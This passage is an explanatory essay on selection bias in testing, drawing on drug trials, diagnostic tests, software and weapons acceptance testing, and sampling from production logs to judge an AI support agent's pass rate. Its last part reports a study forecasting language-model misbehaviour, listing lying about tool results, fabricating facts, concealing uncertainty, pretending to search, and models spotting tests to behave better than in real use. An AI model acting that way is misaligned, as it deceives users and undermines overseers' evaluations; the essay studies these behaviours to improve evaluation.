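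All three differences make the drugs look better in trials with a run-in, but all three could be due to chance. Murphy and colleagues' conclusion that run-ins were not associated with a difference in treatment effect is a little too reassuring. Their best estimate is that the relative risk is 5% lower in trials with a run-in, with a 95% interval from 10% lower to 1% higher. If it were 10% lower, a drug that really cuts events by 12% would appear to cut them by 21%.

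Hulshof and colleagues list higher estimated efficacy among their key points as an effect of run-ins. This overstates the evidence, because only four trials without a run-in had usable data on symptoms. Earlier reviews they cite also had mixed results. Antidepressants for children looked more effective in trials with a run-in, but drugs for anxiety and alcohol addiction did not.

### Testing people who have already responded

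A randomised withdrawal trial is even more selective, because it includes only patients who already seem to be doing well on the drug. Patients first take the drug knowing what it is, and researchers pick those who appear to respond. They then randomly assign these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo, without telling them which they are getting. If the drug works, more people should relapse on the placebo.

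The FDA describes such a trial of nifedipine in 28 people with a form of angina (chest pain) caused by spasms in the heart's arteries. None of the 13 who stayed on the drug had to leave the trial early. Of the 15 who switched to a placebo, five left early, and six either left early or had a heart attack. This difference was enough to show an effect, even with so few patients and only four weeks of placebo.

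But such a trial can't show how many new patients would respond. It could produce the same result whether the drug helps nine in ten people who try it or only one in ten. The FDA says the drug's label, the official information for doctors and patients, should make clear that an ordinary patient may benefit much less than the people in the trial did.

Software teams run a similar test when they check that a new version of an agent still handles the conversations the old version got right. This works well for finding newly introduced faults, but it gives a poor estimate of the pass rate.

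### What a control group does to the bias

The covariance formula shows why selection does less damage in these trials. Let y₁ be 1 if a patient would recover with the drug, let y₀ be 1 if the same patient would recover without it, and let s be the patient's chance of getting into the trial. The trial measures the difference in recovery between the two groups. As an estimate of the drug's average effect on all patients, it has a bias of

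Cov(s, y₁) / E[s] − Cov(s, y₀) / E[s].

If a drug company picks patients who would recover anyway, recovery rises in both the treated and control groups, and the increases cancel out when the trial compares them. The result is biased only if the company picks patients whom the drug helps more or less than others. Even then, random assignment makes the comparison valid for the kind of people who took part. An agent's pass rate has no control group to compare against, so each easy case added to the test set raises it.

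The shop could create a control group by giving the same test cases to its human operators. Suppose they handle 90% of easy conversations correctly and 65% of hard ones, which comes to 85% overall. In the tilted test set described at the start, hard conversations were half as likely to be included as easy ones.

| | Agent | Operators | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 86% | 85% | 1 point |
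| Tilted test set | 90% | 87.2% | 2.8 points |

The tilt toward easier cases adds four points to the agent's score but only 1.8 points to its lead over the operators. Some bias remains in the lead because the agent loses more points on hard cases than the operators do. The bias would cancel out only if both lost the same number of points.

A control group can also reveal harm in patients chosen because they seemed to benefit. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, in people who had recently had a heart attack. It admitted only patients in whom a drug had already cut the extra beats by at least 70%, so all of them would have counted as successes if success had meant fewer extra beats. But the drugs more than doubled the death rate compared with placebo.

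Some patients died during the first trial's run-in, the stage used to select participants. Everyone was taking a drug at that point, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths. In a second trial, of a drug called ethmosin, the researchers compared the drug with a placebo during the run-in too. Nineteen patients died on the drug and one died on the placebo, and the trial stopped early.

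Tests without a control group can mislead even when the selection seems to work against the product. In a trial of the blood pressure drug captopril, all the participants had failed to respond to a combination of three other drugs. The researchers randomly assigned some to captopril and put the rest back on the combination. About a quarter of the second group now responded. If the researchers had switched everyone to a new drug and seen a quarter respond, they might have credited the drug with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

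The same thing happens when engineers change an agent and rerun only the cases it failed. If the shop's agent still had a 95% chance of passing an easy case and a 50% chance of passing a hard one, the unchanged agent would pass about 63% of its failed cases on a second attempt. To find out whether a change helped, the engineers need to rerun the old version on those cases too.

### Medical tests are a closer parallel

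Studies of diagnostic tests resemble agent tests more than drug trials do, because they report the share of people the test classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Neither figure is a comparison with a control group, which could cancel out the effect of selection.

The easiest people to recruit for a study of a diagnostic test are often patients with advanced disease and healthy volunteers. Both groups are easy to classify, so the test looks more accurate than it would be among people who come to a clinic with unclear symptoms. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias.

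In this invented example, a blood test detects 95% of advanced cancers and 60% of early ones, and 40% of the cancers a clinic sees are advanced. The test correctly gives a negative result for 98% of healthy volunteers but only 80% of people with other illnesses that cause similar symptoms. The last row assumes that the clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer.

| | Based on advanced cases and healthy volunteers | Based on the clinic's own patients |
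|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 74% |
| Specificity | 98% | 80% |
| Positive results that are correct | 95 of 113 (84%) | 74 of 254 (29%) |

A doctor who relied on the first column would think a positive result meant cancer five times out of six, when in fact more than two-thirds of positive results are wrong. Yet every figure in the first column could come from an honest and careful study. Testing clear-cut cases first also makes sense, because a test that can't tell advanced cancer from good health isn't worth developing.

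The shop would make the same mistake if it tested refund decisions only on clearly valid or clearly fraudulent claims. Its agent could get nearly all of these right and still do badly on the claims in between.

### Does it matter who pays for the trial?

The FDA largely lets the sponsor, usually the company that hopes to sell the drug, decide whether to use enrichment. This lets companies select participants who are likely to make the drug look good, but it is hard to tell how often they do. In the main comparison by Murphy and colleagues, industry supported 31 of the 32 trials with a run-in and 70 of the 76 without one. Run-ins therefore don't distinguish company trials from others in this sample, which has too few independent trials to show whether sponsors' choices affect results.

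Even if company trials report better results, the choice of patients is only one possible reason. A company might also compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, though trial registration makes this harder to hide. In trials without blinding, staff might judge outcomes generously because they know which patients got the drug. Better results could also arise without bias, because large trials are expensive and companies abandon many weak drugs early. The drugs they go on to test on thousands of people should therefore be better than average.

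To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare trials of the same drug that had different sponsors, much as Buchka and colleagues compared authors' tests of their own DNA methods with later neutral tests. They would also need to know which patients each sponsor had left out.

### What makes enrichment defensible

The FDA accepts enrichment partly because companies nearly always set the selection rules before the trial starts. Once patients have been randomly assigned, it doesn't accept dropping those who take too few pills from the analysis. People who take their pills reliably tend to have better outcomes even when the pills are placebos, so the two groups would no longer be comparable if the others were removed.

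The company must also disclose whom it tested. The FDA wants the company to explain in the trial report and on the label how it selected patients, and to mention on the label any groups it didn't study. If only half the people screened passed the entry test, the company should state this in the report and discuss what it means for other patients.

When a trial enrolls only one group, regulators can limit approval to that group. The FDA approved a combination of isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine for heart failure only in patients who identified as black, because the supporting trial had enrolled only such patients. Earlier studies had suggested a much smaller effect in white patients, and confirming that effect would have taken a trial of about 16,000 people.

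A restriction like this works only if doctors can recognise the right patients before treatment. A laboratory test can identify tumours with too much HER2, but a doctor can't put each new patient through a company's run-in. The shop would face the same problem if its agent had passed a test of easy conversations. It could release the agent for those and send the rest to human operators only if its software could tell from a customer's first message whether the conversation would be easy.

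The FDA also encourages companies to include some patients who lack the characteristic the trial selects for, unless there is good reason to think the drug won't work in them. This matters more when there are many such patients or the drug can cause serious harm. If only 10% of patients have the characteristic and nobody knows whether the drug helps the other 90%, the company should find out and publish the answer.

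These recommendations are not legally binding, and the FDA makes exceptions. It will approve a drug tested only in a selected group, and considers it generally unreasonable to delay an important advance because there is little information about people outside that group. It may ask for further studies after approval.

### How openly do trials report their run-ins?

Companies often fall short of this standard of disclosure. *Medication adherence during the run-in phase of clinical trials* (Davies, Vrijens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 drug trials, 33 of them sponsored by industry, in which people had to take their medicine reliably during a run-in period to enter the main trial. Only 15 trials reported how many people they excluded after the run-in, and together they excluded 2,449 of 8,333 (29%). None of the 34 trials published data on how reliably people took their medicine during the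 run-in, so readers couldn't tell how many were excluded for not taking it reliably.

Thirty-one of the 34 trials set a threshold, most often 80% of doses. Eight also let the investigator use discretion or opinion in deciding who could continue. Investigators' preferences could therefore influence the selection, though the review has no evidence on how they used this discretion.

Even a strict threshold sorts people badly over a short period, and half the run-ins lasted two weeks or less. With one pill a day for 14 days, a participant has to take at least 12 pills to meet an 80% threshold. Someone who takes 90% of their pills in the long run has about a 16% chance of being excluded, and someone who takes only 70% has about the same chance of being admitted.

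The review covers only trials with publicly available protocols and analysis plans, and companies that publish neither may report even less. One of its four authors works for AARDEX, which sells electronic devices for monitoring whether patients take their medicine. AARDEX therefore has a commercial interest in the review's criticism of pill counts, the most common alternative. The review's finding that exclusion figures are missing is much easier for others to check.

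The same researchers have since published a *Guideline for the Measurement, Analysis and Reporting of Medication Adherence* (2026), based on two rounds of surveys that began with 49 experts. Under its 20 items, researchers should choose participants by a measure fixed in advance, not at the investigator's discretion. They should also report how many people entered the run-in, how many they excluded and why, and whether those excluded differed from those who continued. The guideline appeared in April 2026, so it is too early to know whether companies will follow it.

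An evaluator could likewise report how many cases they considered for an approval test set, how many they dropped and why, and how the dropped cases differed from the rest. They could also run the agent on the dropped cases and report how it did. That would put nobody at risk, whereas a drug company may have ethical reasons not to treat the patients it excluded.

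## What does acceptance testing of software and weapons show?

Drug companies have to satisfy a regulator, but buyers of software and weapons usually decide for themselves whether a product is good enough. In acceptance testing, the customer checks the finished product against agreed tests before taking delivery. The supplier often writes these tests because it knows the product best. The shop would rely on its supplier in this way if it bought its support agent and approved it using the supplier's sample conversations.

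A supplier has an obvious reason to write easy tests. But in experiments on software testing, even people who had nothing to gain from a pass preferred tests that show a program working.

### Tests that show a program working

A positive test checks that a program does what its specification, the written description of its behaviour, requires. If the specification says that an order form accepts phone numbers made of digits, a positive test enters digits. A more challenging test might enter a plus sign, as a customer abroad would. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993) reports that testers ran about four positive tests for each one that challenged the program, a tendency it calls positive-test bias.

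Software testers took most of their ideas for tests from the specification. In two experiments reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994), testers tended to check only the functions that the specification described. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994), testers were asked to think aloud, and the specification again seemed to drive their ideas for tests. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification made one up and still wrote mostly positive tests.

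Expertise and fuller specifications only partly reduced the bias, and fuller specifications helped in just one of the two experiments by Teasley and colleagues. The advanced testers in this research were senior undergraduates and graduate students, so we can't tell from their results how much a career in testing helps. Working testers report a similar pattern. For *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm asked 60 practitioners what share of their test cases were negative, meaning tests that go beyond normal, expected use. Of the 52 who gave a figure, 35 said a quarter or less.

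Negative tests find more defects than positive ones. Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark observed this in several studies of test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. In an experiment with volunteers at the software company Infosys in India, 29% of the test cases were negative, but they revealed 71% of the defects detected. On average, a negative test found about six times as many defects as a positive one. The researchers had told one of the three groups to write negative tests, so the share without prompting was probably below 29%.

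However, four positive tests for each challenging one would be the right mix for estimating the pass rate of the shop's agent if the positive tests were easy conversations and the challenging ones were hard, because 80% of the shop's real conversations are easy. If only half were easy, the agent's true pass rate would be 72.5%, but the same test set would still give it 86%. The ratio is a problem only when it differs from real use, which the experiments didn't measure.

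### Motive or habit?

The shop's engineers might choose easy cases because they want the agent to pass, or because people naturally test what they expect to work. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combines four experiments that help separate these explanations. In the first, 43 master's students at the University of Oulu in Finland wrote test cases on paper for MusicFone, a program that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. They never ran the program. They got bonus marks for taking part, and no product launch depended on their tests.

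The researchers listed 18 possible tests of what the specification stated and 50 that went beyond it. They excluded invalid tests, along with one student who had written only invalid ones, and analysed the remaining 371 tests by 42 students. Every student covered a larger share of the first list than of the second. This is a harsh standard, because a student who wrote five tests of each kind would count as biased for covering 28% of the first list and 10% of the second. But the students also wrote far more specification-based tests than other tests, even though their teachers had encouraged them in every lecture to think beyond the specification.

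Half the students had 30 minutes and regular reminders of the time, and the other half had an hour. The group with an hour wrote 197 tests and the hurried group wrote 174. Of the 23 extra tests, 21 only checked the specification, so the extra time produced almost no more challenging tests. Time pressure didn't increase the bias in this experiment, but it did significantly when Salman and colleagues pooled the results with those of three repetitions. The pooled result is more reliable than one experiment with 42 people, though results differed between the sites.

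These students had no stake in the program, so wanting it to pass can't explain what they did. The psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that people test expected cases as a general habit, and that the habit is often sensible. They start from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "increasing by 2" and tried sets such as 6, 8, 10. Wason said yes each time, because the real rule was any increasing numbers. Only a set they expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7, could show them that their guess was too narrow.

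Wason's puzzle is unusual, because every set that fits the guess also fits the real rule. More generally, let t be the share of all cases that have some property, h the share that a hypothesis predicts will have it, and b the share for which both are true. The chance that one test proves the hypothesis wrong is

(h − b) / h for a case expected to have the property, and

(t − b) / (1 − h) for a case expected not to have it.

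If the hypothesis predicts about the right number of cases, then h equals t and the two numerators are the same, so testing expected cases is more informative whenever h is below one half. Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a hypothesis predicts it in 100 people, 60 of whom have it. Checking someone predicted to have it reveals an error 40% of the time, compared with 4.4% (40 in 900) for someone else.

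This argument reverses for a working product, because success is the common case. Suppose the shop's engineers expect the agent to pass 86 of every 100 conversations. They are right about the total, but six of the conversations they expect to pass will fail, and six they expect to fail will pass. Testing an expected pass reveals a mistake 7% of the time, while testing an expected failure does so 43% of the time. So although testing for the expected result works well when diagnosing rare diseases, testing expected passes is a poor way to check an agent that is usually right.

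Klayman and Ha cite experiments suggesting that people concentrate more on cases they expect to succeed when they are rewarded for each success than when they are rewarded only for finding the correct rule. A builder whose score rises with every passed case is in a similar position. The experiments on software testing show that testers favor such cases even without that reward, but none of them paid some testers for passes and others for faults, so they can't show how much a reward would add.

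### Changing the task instead of the tester

Cancelling the engineers' launch bonus would remove neither this habit nor the bias that comes from taking a side. Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, reviewed 65 articles and concluded that software teams still lack good methods for reducing bias. They cite older research which found that warnings, descriptions of the bias and simple feedback rarely worked, and that extended training was expensive. The alternative is to redesign the task so that the bias does less harm.

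One such change is to tell testers which kinds of input they must cover. Čaušević and colleagues propose adding equivalence partitioning to test-driven development. In this method, a tester divides all possible inputs, including invalid ones, into classes whose members the program should treat alike, and writes tests for each class. For the shop, the classes might include refund requests within the rules, requests outside them and requests that the rules partly allow. Someone still has to choose the classes and can leave one out.

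The shop could also use people's tendency to follow the specification when they write tests. If its written policy includes a rule for refunds on gifts, an engineer who writes one test for each rule will test that case too. This works only for situations that the policy's writers thought of.

A third option is to change the question. In a later version of Wason's puzzle, experimenters called sets that fit the rule "DAX" and all others "MED". People solved this version much more often, although they ran even fewer tests that they expected to fail. They treated MED as a second rule and looked for examples of it too. The shop might benefit similarly from asking one engineer to work out which conversations the agent gets wrong and collect examples, though nobody in these studies tried this with test sets.

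Reviews by colleagues may also help. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, interviewed 12 testers and identified 20 influences on the kind of tests they write. Time pressure led testers towards tests that confirm the specification, while experience and reviews of the test set by other project members led them away from these. The findings rest on testers' own accounts, from a single setting with dedicated testing teams.

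Having an AI system design the tests may not remove confirmation bias either. In *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, Salman, Waseem and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in test cases designed by an old version of ChatGPT. Based on what they found, they proposed using several AI agents together to reduce it.

### Drawing tests in proportion to use

These remedies produce more challenging tests, but they don't show how many such tests an approval test set should contain. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Labs, describes a method for deciding this in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). It uses an operational profile, a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In practice, the profile lists everything the system does, with the probability of each, and the team divides its test cases in the same proportions.

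Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives an example adapted from a call-forwarding service. Forwarding faxes made up 17% of use, so the team gave it 85 of its 500 test cases.

The table shows the results of applying the method to 200 test cases for the shop's agent, which passes 95% of easy conversations and 50% of hard ones. The last column shows the results if the vendor expects disputes and complaints to be half as common as they are.

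| Kind of conversation | Share of real use | Tests, with true shares | Tests, with hard shares halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a parcel is (easy) | 50% | 100 | 112 |
| How to return something (easy) | 30% | 60 | 68 |
| Disputed refund (hard) | 14% | 28 | 14 |
| Complaint about several orders (hard) | 6% | 12 | 6 |
| Expected score | | 86% | 90.5% |

Giving each kind of conversation 50 tests would lower the expected score to 72.5%. If the tests match the true share of each kind of conversation, the score matches the agent's real pass rate. With the vendor's shares, the agent passes the 88% threshold, even though the vendor followed the method exactly.

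Musa's method is less strict about how testers choose inputs within each kind of task. Testers divide the possible inputs into classes and choose among the classes with equal probability. If nine in ten disputed refunds concerned damaged goods and the rest fell into two rarer classes, each class would still get about a third of the tests of disputed refunds, so the score for those refunds would not reflect real use.

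Some tasks also matter more than their frequency suggests. If one conversation in 1,000 involves someone trying to claim another customer's refund, a set of 200 tests drawn in proportion to use will probably include none. Musa allows extra tests for critical operations, and testers can use the weights in the profile to correct the overall score for these additions.

A conversation also has several steps, and customers react to what the agent does. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a usage model for systems used in several steps, which lists a system's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to the next. If 30% of customers argue when the agent refuses a refund, and 30% of those argue again after a second refusal, then 9% of refused customers argue at least twice. An evaluator can generate test conversations from these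 probabilities instead of deciding case by case how persistent a customer should be.

### Who estimates the proportions?

An operational profile moves the builder's influence from choosing cases to estimating how often each kind occurs. This is an improvement because a buyer can question a short list of percentages more easily than hundreds of separate choices. Musa suggests basing the percentages on data from an earlier release or a similar system, measurements in the field or, for a new product, the business case that persuaded managers to approve it. But if none of these is available, the team makes a reasonable estimate.

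A business case is a risky source for an approval test, because whoever wrote it wanted managers to approve the product and had little reason to predict that many customers would bring complicated complaints. The shop could ask its own operators how often such complaints occur, or count them in its old support tickets.

Musa argues that a profile with errors is far better than none. This is probably true for deciding where to look for faults, since even a rough profile keeps testers from neglecting a common task. It is less convincing for a pass mark, because in the table an error of ten percentage points in the share of hard conversations changes the decision. Musa also reports that customers of the phone company AT&T had a tenth as many problems with a switching system after the company adopted his wider approach, which includes the profile. That figure compares two releases of one product,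 which may have differed in other ways. Musa also had a stake in the method, since he taught courses on it.

The approach includes a rule for ending the final test. Testers plot each failure on a chart against the amount of use so far, and the point's position determines whether they accept the software, reject it or continue testing. In the phone example, the team had to continue after the first two failures, but the third came late enough for them to accept the product. If the customer agrees to the chart before the test, the supplier can't stop just because the results look good.

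### Two disputed army vehicles

When a government buys a weapon, its own staff may want the weapon to pass its tests as much as the supplier does. An officer who has spent years on a new vehicle has a budget and a schedule to protect. Two American vehicles became well-known examples of the disputes this can cause.

Critics accused the US Army of testing the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, against targets that were too easy to hit. In August 1985, after new tests, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun because he judged that the improvement it offered was not worth the cost.

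The dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry, was about how to test what happens when a weapon hits it. James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, wanted to fire at vehicles loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in battle. A vehicle without them is an easy test case, because it leaves out the things most likely to burn or explode. Others preferred to test components and calculate the rest with computer models. GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, reported that disagreements of this kind were slowing such tests across the armed forces. POGO, an advocacy group that supports independent testing, says in *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* that Burton's tests had disastrous results and forced the Army to improve the Bradley's armour and fire protection.

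### An independent test office

Congress had already tried to deal with the conflict of interest in 1983, when it created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). An operational test is a field test under realistic conditions, with typical soldiers, sailors or pilots using the weapon. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) explains that Congress acted after reports that the people responsible for buying weapons also oversaw these tests, and that the armed forces were receiving weapons that performed poorly.

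The separation is only partial. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have an agency that plans and runs their tests. DOT&E approves the plans and monitors the tests. Before full production begins, it reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and the weapon is fit for combat, but it doesn't decide whether to buy the weapon.

GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined six weapons, including the Tomahawk cruise missile and the Aquila drone. The tests had serious problems with planning, realism and analysis, and tended to make the weapons look better than they would probably be in combat. GAO also reviewed the new office's reports to Congress. Every one contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and the errors consistently favoured the weapon or the test. In three of the six production decisions, GAO found no sign that the office had done anything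 except support the decision.

The law may still have made a difference. The office had no permanent director until April 1985 and was short of staff at first, and GAO had no comparable set of earlier tests. GAO also chose its six weapons from ten candidates, partly because they had similar missions, and the four it left out included the Bradley and the Sergeant York. Officials had cancelled the Sergeant York after tests, so leaving it out may have made testing seem less influential than it was.

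By 1997 GAO was more positive. It studied 13 weapons and found that DOT&E had made thorough and realistic testing more likely. Pressure from the office led to more testing of eight weapons and more realistic tests of nine, and in five cases the office reached a different conclusion from the armed service. DOT&E also forced tests of the C-17 transport aircraft that confirmed limits on dropping large numbers of paratroopers from planes in close formation.

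Stricter testing sometimes helped the weapon's case. DOT&E insisted that the Army test its new Longbow Apache helicopter alongside the older model, which served as a control group. In the exercises, the new helicopters scored 300 kills and never hit their own side, while the older ones scored 75 and hit their own side 34 times.

GAO attributes the office's effectiveness to its independence and its right to report directly to Congress. Neither is guaranteed, and in 1994 the Defense Department proposed reducing the office's authority after an advisory panel complained of unnecessary oversight. GAO opposed the change, and Congress did not adopt it.

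### What the extra tests cost

The armed services often complained that DOT&E demanded more tests than they needed or could afford. According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), DOT&E oversaw 454 programmes between 2010 and 2014, and service officials named 42 (9%) that had a significant dispute with it. GAO examined ten of the most serious disputes.

DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten cases. Three disputes had considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule, and two of these, over the F-35 fighter and a new version of the DDG-51 destroyer, involved hundreds of millions of dollars in additional costs. The other seven had more limited effects. GAO says the two sides disagree because programme managers have to meet cost and schedule targets, so when development runs late, cutting tests can look like a reasonable way to catch up.

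POGO cites the small number of disputes as evidence that independent testing doesn't cause gridlock. That is reasonable, but an office that approved every plan would have no disputes. GAO's ten detailed cases are better evidence that the office's objections had merit. They can't show whether it also let weak test plans through, because GAO looked only at programmes where the office had objected.

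## Does sampling test cases from production logs remove the bias?

Production logs record what real users asked a deployed system and what it did. If a computer draws the test cases from these logs at random, the builder no longer decides which logged conversations enter the test. But the builder may still influence what the logs contain, which period the sample covers and how the grader judges the answers.

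### Why a random draw removes the tilt

A sampling frame is the list from which someone draws a sample. Suppose the shop's frame is a log of all 100,000 conversations from one month, and a computer picks 900 of them at random. Every conversation has the same inclusion probability, 0.9%, so the covariance in the bias formula is zero on average, even if the engineers don't know which conversations are hard.

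Chance still causes some error. With 900 random cases, the shop's agent will usually score within 2.3 points of its true pass rate of 86%.

The computer also has to sample conversations, not individual messages. Suppose an easy conversation contains two customer messages and a hard one contains six. If the computer picks messages at random and tests the conversations they belong to, each hard conversation is three times as likely to be picked as each easy one. Hard conversations will then make up 43% of the test instead of 20%, and the agent will score about 76%, even though nobody has cheated.

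The sample also has to be final. If the engineers can replace a case because it looks odd, or draw a new sample after a bad score, their judgement again affects which cases are in the test set.

### How OpenAI simulates a release

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations with a model that the company has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They were interested in how often a model misbehaves, for example by lying about what a tool returned, and not in how many tasks it completes. The method has five steps:

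1. Draw user messages at random from conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
4. Freeze a grader for each kind of misbehaviour (here, written instructions for another language model) and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
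5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The shop could take last month's conversations up to a message such as "my parcel arrived broken and I want my money back", and see how the new agent would reply. OpenAI's simulation stops after one reply because, in early experiments, simulating more didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The shop would probably have to simulate more of the conversation, since an agent can give a good first answer and still pay the wrong refund four messages later.

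Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test, it classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. Replay therefore gives a model less opportunity to detect a test and behave better than it would in real use.

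### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first was OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which covers nine of the 20 kinds and comes from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The second was to assume that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

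In 13 cases across three releases, one of the nine kinds became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. The two methods gave different answers in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these five concerned extremist content, where the difficult prompts produced no unsafe replies from any model and so gave no prediction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the difficult prompts did slightly better, with 9 correct to the simulation's 8.

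The simulation also gave reasonable estimates of the rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if 10 replies in 100,000 were bad, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming no change. It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows three kinds for which the simulation did better and three for which it did worse, with rates per 100,000 replies.

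| Misbehaviour | Old model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Remarking that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation forecast that it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so its actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The average score gives common behaviours more weight, and fabricated facts and calculator hacking together account for more than the whole deficit in that score.

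Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times. This comparison favors the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least that much in those cases. A company also can't tell before a release which rates will change. Still, a method that can predict a threefold rise in lying about tools is useful even if it is no better on average, since the no-change assumption can never predict a rise.

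The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although it revised them after the release. During the analysis, it found two errors in its registered figures, both of which had made the simulation look better. Correcting them weakened the evidence that the simulation beat the difficult prompts from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and the team no longer considers this result confirmatory. The forecasts for the two earlier releases were all retrospective.

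### Representative is not the same as protected

The difficult prompts were a poor guide to real use partly because OpenAI had selected them to make models fail. A builder that wants its agent to pass does the opposite. The experiment therefore shows that a random sample of real conversations can predict real behaviour better than a deliberately hard set, but not how well random sampling works when the testers want a high score.

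To test this, researchers would need a third set of prompts, chosen by people who gain if the model passes. The covariance formula implies that a random draw would remove that bias too, as long as nobody interferes with the draw. But OpenAI built the model, filtered the logs, drew the sample and wrote the graders, so the study can't show what would happen if a builder filtered the logs or wrote the graders to favor its own model.

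### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by simulating GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time with conversations from its own users. Any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation.

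The largest errors came mainly from this second source. If the simulation had matched the real product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live service, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging, because engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But even a perfect random sample of conversations can give a badly wrong answer if the test setup is unrealistic.

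### Agents that use tools

Agents make this harder because they change things outside the conversation. The shop can't pay out real refunds during a test, and OpenAI can't let an unreleased coding agent delete files or leak information.

OpenAI therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The model simulating the tools could look up four things:

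- what the tools had returned in the original session
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time
- a database of tool responses from other sessions
- network services, which it could read but not change

To measure realism, the researchers showed a third model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time.

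This is a strong result, but the judge and the tool simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a judge may overlook unrealistic details that it would have produced itself. A forecast also needs more than simulations that look real. As a further check, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4's own sessions and found rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. They chose these sessions at random, but only from those for which they had a full copy of the code.

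The shop's tools are simpler than a programmer's. A simulated payment system could look up the order as it stood on the day of the conversation, accept or refuse the refund by the same rules, and record the payment without moving money.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

An evaluator without access to a company's logs might use public conversations such as WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent logs. WildChat correctly showed which of two models misbehaved less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

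That average is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but accuracy varied widely between kinds of misbehaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished work. About two-thirds of the conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

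Public chats would be a poor substitute for the shop's own records, because a random sample represents only the collection it comes from and few WildChat conversations are about returning shoes.

### Requests that never reach the logs

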